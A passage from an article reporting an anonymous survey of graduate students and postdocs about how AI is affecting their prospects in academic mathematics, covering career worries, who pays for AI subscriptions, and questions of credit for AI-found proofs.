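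Students and postdoctoral researchers have the most to lose, but most prominent voices in the debate have secure jobs. To hear from people without such jobs, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an anonymous online survey from 17 September to 8 October, reported in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. They asked colleagues to circulate it through departmental email lists, and it also spread by word of mouth. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, and a majority worked in pure mathematics.

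Of the 266 people who answered a question about their chance of staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said it had gone down over the previous couple of months. The question didn't measure by how much. People who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, and Brandenberger and colleagues don't present the survey as rigorous research. But almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October, so the share may have been higher afterwards.

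Respondents with different opinions of AI agreed most in their worries about its effects beyond mathematics, the strain on people who review papers, and unequal access to computing. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% were already paying at least part of the cost themselves, and 23% had access through their department or university. One respondent feared that the job market would become a contest between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't.

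The written answers raise the same questions as the rival standards. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between buying a professor $2,000 of computing and hiring a postdoc at $40,000 a year. The computing is the better purchase if the university wants only answers, but it doesn't provide people who can explain those answers and teach the next generation. Another respondent suggested that journals should refuse any paper whose author can't supply a video lecture explaining it. That would be a simple version of Weinreich's test of understanding, and it would work for AI-generated proofs too.

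Some respondents had already adapted to the old system of credit. One had published a couple of papers that were mostly write-ups of proofs found by AI. They were good for the respondent's CV, but the respondent was "not proud of them".
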